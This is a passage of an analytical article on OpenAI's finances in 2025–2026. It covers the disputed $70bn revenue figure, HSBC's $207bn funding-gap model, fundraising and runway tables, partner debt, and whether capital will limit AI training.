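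It is less clear who produced the $70bn figure. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's own investors, and a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI. But according to a Reuters story published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, the company itself had indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event. The Information, as cited in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, traced the number to one unnamed investor, who had made an estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

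The investor may have applied Friar's 70% to the wrong starting point. Earlier reports had put annualised revenue above $40bn in mid-August, and 1.7 times $40bn is $68bn. The August figure also included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI had stopped receiving that income around April.

The restatement for partner sales is harder to reproduce. Reuters found that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of what it earns through them. If OpenAI's partners kept a similar share, a $20bn difference would require $125bn of partner sales, which is impossible for a company of this size, so most of the $20bn would have to come from sales for which OpenAI records no revenue.

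OpenAI's quarterly revenue supports the figure of $50bn in annualised revenue. If annualised revenue grew 70% to $50bn during the quarter, it started at about $29bn and averaged about $40bn. That average would produce $10bn in a quarter, which is what OpenAI reported for the third quarter. Growth of 70% to $70bn would have produced nearly $14bn.

On 9 October, the day after the correction, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of at least $70bn by the end of the year, this time as a forecast. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said that the figure was still $50bn at the end of November, about 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for. They largely blamed the poor reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. A 20% shortfall implies a target of about $62.5bn, roughly where OpenAI would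 have been on a steady path from $50bn to $70bn. Annualised revenue would have to grow by 40% in December to reach $70bn on time.

This only slightly weakens the forecast for 2026. OpenAI had revenue of $22.4bn in the first three quarters, and a fourth quarter at an annual rate of $50bn would add $12.5bn, for a total of $34.9bn. The forecast of $105bn for 2027 is much more vulnerable, because revenue that year would have to average about twice its present rate. If the annual rate rose steadily from $50bn in January, it would have to reach about $160bn by December.

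OpenAI told the Journal that its advertising business was growing fast and that it saw new opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. 박 reports that ChatGPT advertising has reached $3bn in annualised revenue. In September 2025 OpenAI forecast that free users and new products would bring in about $2bn in 2026 and $10bn in 2027, so advertising appears to be roughly on schedule. But it is far too small to offset a stall in subscriptions and business sales.

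### How earlier forecasts turned out

OpenAI has predicted its revenue well so far. In early 2025 it expected about $12.7bn for the year, and in September about $13bn. The audited figure was $13.07bn. For 2026 it forecast $30bn in both September 2025 and February 2026, then about $36bn in the July presentation, and it now expects $35bn.

OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn were accurate only for 2025, the one forecast year that has ended. It first expected to burn $7bn, later raised the forecast to $9bn, and burned $8bn. Its forecast for 2026 has risen from $8bn to $17bn, then to $25bn and now to $45bn, more than five times the original figure. The last revision is the most worrying, because OpenAI made the $25bn forecast after the year had begun.

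OpenAI chose some of these increases. It decides how many models to train and whether to develop its own chips, so its burn forecast is partly a budget, which it has repeatedly raised as it came to expect more revenue. Other overruns came from forecasting errors, such as not anticipating the computing capacity it bought at short notice in 2025.

The December figure for 2027 is the first known case of OpenAI lowering its expected burn for a coming year, and the reduction relies on $43bn of additional expected revenue. No separate forecast has leaked since February 2026 for 2028 or 2029, the years that account for most of the earlier increases.

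## The funding gap and how long the money can last

In November 2025 OpenAI was telling investors that it would burn about $115bn through 2029. Wallstreetcn's *Tech giants are frantically issuing bonds, is OpenAI next?* (2025) describes a model that analysts at HSBC, a British bank, published on 24 November, soon after OpenAI had agreed to buy $250bn of computing from Microsoft and $38bn from Amazon. The analysts estimated a funding gap of $207bn by 2030, the amount OpenAI would have to raise on top of the cash and credit it could already count on.

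### How HSBC arrived at $207bn

According to Techzine, HSBC's revenue forecast was based partly on the bank's expectation that ChatGPT would grow from 800 million users to about 3 billion by 2030, or 44% of the world's adults outside China. HSBC also expected the share of users who pay to rise from 5% to 10%, which would increase OpenAI's paying customers from 40 million to 300 million.

Business customers seem to matter even more to the forecast. ITdaily's *‘OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030’* presents revenue of $129bn from consumers and $386bn from businesses as OpenAI's own, but these figures make more sense as the size of the whole market, because Wallstreetcn puts OpenAI's total revenue in 2030 at $213.6bn. HSBC expected OpenAI's market share to fall from 71% to 56%. A 56% share of the consumer market would be $72bn, leaving $141bn to come from businesses, or 37% of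 the business market.

HSBC expected OpenAI to pay $792bn for cloud and AI infrastructure between the second half of 2025 and 2030. The annual bill would exceed revenue in every year before 2030. In 2030 it would be $206.8bn, or 97% of revenue, leaving about $7bn for staff and everything else.

Press accounts disagree about another figure, a data-centre rental bill of $620bn. investingLive and *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) treat it as part of the $792bn, while Techzine and ITdaily call it an annual bill. It is almost certainly annual. OpenAI had contracted for 36 gigawatts of capacity, and HSBC expected only a third of it to be running by 2030. A third of $620bn is $206.7bn, which matches the rent for 2030. The full $620bn a year would be due only once all 36 gigawatts were running.

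The gap itself comes from adding OpenAI's expected free cash flow to the money it already had available. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cumulative free cash flow to 2030 | −282 |
| Nvidia's investment and the sale of shares in the chip maker AMD | +26 |
| Undrawn debt and equity facilities | +24 |
| Available cash | +17.5 |
| Sum of these items | −214.5 |
| Gap that HSBC reported | −207 |

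Lichtenberg reports that HSBC expected OpenAI's cumulative free cash flow to be negative, while Techzine and ITdaily both present the $282bn as money OpenAI would have. The arithmetic supports Lichtenberg. Free cash flow is already net of rent, so setting a positive $282bn against the $792bn would count the rent twice and produce a gap of $442.5bn.

The negative reading comes within $7.5bn of HSBC's total, so the press accounts probably leave out a small item. They also differ on a $10bn safety buffer, which ITdaily includes in the $207bn and Techzine adds on top, for a total of $217bn. Techzine's version fits better, since including the buffer would raise the sum of the parts to $224.5bn.

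HSBC's estimate has held up well. OpenAI's own forecast at the time implied it would burn $69bn from 2026 to 2030, about a quarter of HSBC's figure. By July 2026, OpenAI was forecasting $278bn for those years. That almost matches HSBC's $282bn, which also covers the second half of 2025, when OpenAI burned about $5.5bn.

OpenAI's and HSBC's forecasts rest on different assumptions. Stan reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $350bn in 2030, 64% more than HSBC expected, and OpenAI also plans to spend more on compute than HSBC expected. If OpenAI spends as planned but earns only what HSBC forecast, it will burn far more cash than either of them predicted.

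### Could more customers close the gap?

HSBC calculated that OpenAI would earn an extra $194bn between 2026 and 2030 if 20% of users paid instead of 10%, which would nearly close the $207bn funding gap. Another 500 million users would bring in only $36bn. At that rate, OpenAI would need almost 3 billion more users to close the gap, which would mean signing up more than 85% of all adults outside China.

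OpenAI would have to spend part of the $194bn on serving the extra subscribers. At the 39% gross margin of early 2026, about $76bn would be left. Progress in turning users into subscribers has also been slow. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, so a little under 6% were paying.

HSBC said OpenAI could also close the gap by making its models cheaper to run, raising more capital from shareholders such as Microsoft and SoftBank, renegotiating its computing contracts, or borrowing. It thought borrowing might be the hardest, because Oracle and Meta had just borrowed heavily for AI and lenders were growing nervous. HSBC wrote that "less capacity is always better than a liquidity crisis."

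### What OpenAI has raised since

On 31 March 2026, OpenAI closed a $122bn funding round that valued the company at $852bn. It described the money as "committed capital", and much of it had not arrived.

Amazon promised $50bn, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30bn each. But according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon will pay $35bn of its share only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. That leaves at most $87bn of the $122bn round without a reported condition.

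According to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI First-Quarter Cash Burn Reaches $3.7 Billion Ahead of Planned US IPO*, OpenAI's cash and marketable securities rose from about $40bn at the end of December to more than $73bn at the end of March, even though it burned $3.7bn during the quarter. It must therefore have received about $37bn. Even if all of that came from the new round, about $50bn of the unconditional money was still to come.

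OpenAI struggled with its next attempt to raise money. In September it sought $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. It later cut the target to $20bn at $1.25tn and gave investors more time. By early December it had secured about $11bn. One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients were interested.

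OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June but has postponed it to the first half of 2027. The delay also holds up Amazon's $35bn, unless OpenAI reaches the technological milestone first. Borrowing is a poor substitute for now because, Dina reports, OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its debt expensive.

Anthropic had much less trouble, listing in November at a valuation of $1.5tn and raising more than $100bn, according to Dina, though *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) puts the amount raised at $81bn. Investors had at first expected a valuation of $2tn, and Anthropic's has since slipped to $1.4tn. OpenAI is therefore seeking a valuation only 11% below that of a rival with higher revenue and a tiny fraction of its losses. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the gap should be more than 20%,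 which would value OpenAI at less than $1.12tn.

That suggests the price is a large part of OpenAI's problem. Selling $100bn of new shares would give the buyers 8% of the company at a valuation of $1.25tn and 17% at $600bn. OpenAI could probably raise much more at a lower valuation, but existing shareholders would bear the cost, and some of them bought at $852bn. Landymore adds that investors are frustrated by how little they can see of the company's finances, which a lower price would only partly fix.

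### How long the money lasts

Simple estimates of OpenAI's runway differ widely. Cape Fear Advisors divided the roughly $25bn of cash in the 2025 accounts by that year's operating loss of $20.92bn and got about one year, excluding later funding. Dividing the $73bn that OpenAI held in March 2026 by its first-quarter burn gives almost five years. The shorter estimate includes non-cash costs, and the longer one assumes that burn stays at $3.7bn a quarter, although OpenAI now expects to burn $45bn in 2026.

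A better estimate uses the forecast burn for each year. The table below, in billions of dollars, counts the $87bn from March and the $11bn secured since. It leaves out Amazon's conditional $35bn and a $4.7bn bank credit line. The burn figures for 2026 and 2027 come from OpenAI's December forecast, and the 2028 figure comes from its February forecast, the latest available for that year.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
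|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities at start of year | 40 | 93 | 53 |
| Money raised | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash burn | −45 | −40 | −85 |
| Balance at end of year | 93 | 53 | −32 |

On these assumptions, OpenAI runs out of money around August 2028. The Financial Times similarly reported that the March funding would run out by 2028. OpenAI would have to raise more money well before then, because a company with only a few months of cash gets poor terms from investors and suppliers.

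The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the 2028 burn at $85bn. Compute makes up about 77% of all spending in OpenAI's July forecast, which would be about $111bn in 2027.

| Change | Balance at end of 2027, $bn | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | August 2028 |
| Revenue in 2027 is 20% lower | 32 | May 2028 |
| Revenue in 2027 doubles instead of tripling | 18 | March 2028 |
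| Compute spending in 2027 is 20% lower | 75 | November 2028 |
| Amazon pays its $35bn | 88 | January 2029 |

A given percentage change in revenue or compute spending has about the same effect on the funding gap. Over the five years of the July forecast, 10% of revenue is $84bn and 10% of compute is $86bn. But revenue is much harder to predict. HSBC's revenue figure for 2030 is 39% below OpenAI's, while its estimate of the total compute bill is only about 7% lower. Revenue is therefore the bigger risk, and compute is the main thing OpenAI can adjust if revenue falls short.

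If OpenAI raised $100bn by listing in 2027, it would also receive Amazon's $35bn and end the year with $188bn. That would cover the $136bn of burn in the February forecast for 2028 and 2029, after which OpenAI expected a surplus. It would be about $5bn less than the $193bn of burn that the July forecast leaves for 2028 to 2030, after subtracting the latest figures for 2026 and 2027.

### Who else carries the cost

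OpenAI rents most of its computing, so other companies have to pay for the buildings and chips first. *OpenAI's partners are carrying $96 billion in debt* (Edwards, 2025) describes a Financial Times analysis of this borrowing. SoftBank, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed $30bn, and the investment firm Blue Owl and the data-centre builder Crusoe had borrowed $28bn. The partners had therefore borrowed $58bn of the $96bn by then, and the other $38bn was still under negotiation.

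CoreWeave shows how much these companies depend on customers keeping their commitments. In late 2025 it had about $14bn of debt and $39.1bn of future data-centre leases, but expected revenue of only $5bn that year. It planned to cover the difference from $56bn of unfulfilled orders. If a large customer cancelled, CoreWeave would still owe its lenders and landlords.

Lenders had begun to charge for this risk. Credit default swaps insure against a borrower defaulting. Between September and November 2025, the annual price of a five-year swap on Oracle's debt rose by about 0.6 percentage points to 1.04% of the amount insured. The price for CoreWeave's debt rose by about 2.8 points to 6.4%, so insuring $10m of it cost about $640,000 a year.

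But they are still lending. The Information reports that Oracle later received $125bn of orders for $25bn of bonds, even though its existing bonds had been trading at junk levels, the prices typical of risky borrowers. Oracle had reassured investors by promising to raise half the money it needed that year by selling new shares. OpenAI would find this hard to copy because it has no credit rating and is already struggling to sell shares at the price it wants.

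Chip makers and cloud companies also finance OpenAI directly, and much of the money returns to them as orders. Suppose a chip maker invests $10bn in OpenAI, which spends it on chips that cost $4bn to make. The chip maker reports $10bn of sales, and its shares in OpenAI have in effect cost it $4bn. This is a cheap way to support a customer, but if OpenAI failed, the supplier would lose both its investment and OpenAI's future orders.

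In July 2026 OpenAI was discussing up to $250bn of financial backing from Nvidia so it could lease a large data centre in Ohio, according to 黄 (2026) in *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风”*, an article from the Chinese news service 财联社. That is twice the size of the March funding round.

OpenAI has some room to delay its contracted capacity. HSBC expected two-thirds of it to start running only after 2030, and a supplier loses less by postponing an unbuilt data centre. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was spending almost $100bn on backup capacity for unforeseen demand, which would be an obvious place to start cutting. OpenAI has much less freedom with machines that are already running, because their owners have loans to repay. Microsoft and Amazon could use returned chips for their own customers, but a smaller supplier might struggle to find another customer of OpenAI's size.

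The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300bn of bonds that year. Five of them took on $121bn of new debt in 2025, according to Edwards, more than four times their earlier average. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread.

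### Will capital limit training before 2030?

Limited capital is set to slow the growth of OpenAI's compute even if the company's plans succeed. If its computing bill tripled each year from Epoch AI's figure of $50bn for 2026, it would reach $1.35tn in 2029 and about $4tn in 2030. OpenAI's July plan allows a total of $856bn for 2026 through 2030, which is enough for growth of about 65% a year from $50bn.

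The largest training runs could still grow faster than the budget for some years. Each generation of chips delivers more computing per dollar, and final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. OpenAI could triple the size of a final run by moving computing from experiments, though it could then run fewer of them. A shortage of money would therefore probably reduce research before it reduced the size of the biggest models.

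Revenue growth is the best evidence that funding will keep pace. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier. Anthropic also raised more than $80bn in a single sale, even by the lowest reported figure, during what Landymore describes as a broad downturn for the AI industry.

HSBC itself regarded AI as a "megacycle" that could justify enormous spending. Wallstreetcn relays the argument that a productivity gain of even a few hundredths of a percent could pay for the investment, because world output exceeds $110tn a year. But five hundredths of a percent of world output is only $55bn, about a quarter of OpenAI's expected infrastructure bill for 2030. Output would have to be 0.19% higher to match that bill, or 1.9% higher if AI companies captured a tenth of the benefit. Gains of that size are possible. One estimate in the same article is that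 AI may already have raised US labour productivity by 1.3%. But investors would have to pay for the data centres before they knew whether the gains were large enough.

OpenAI is more exposed to a shortage of capital than its main rivals. In late 2025 it expected to burn 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027, according to Fortune, while Anthropic expected to burn about a third in 2026 and 9% in 2027. OpenAI's latest forecasts imply that it will burn 129% of its revenue in 2026 and 38% in 2027. Anthropic now also has the proceeds of its share sale, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for much of their AI spending with profits from their other businesses.

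If only OpenAI ran short of money, its rivals would probably take over much of the computing capacity it gave up, and frontier training overall would slow less than OpenAI's own. It would be more serious if lenders pulled back more widely, because Oracle and CoreWeave would find it harder to build data centers for any customer, and even the largest cloud companies would have to cut back to what their own cash could cover.
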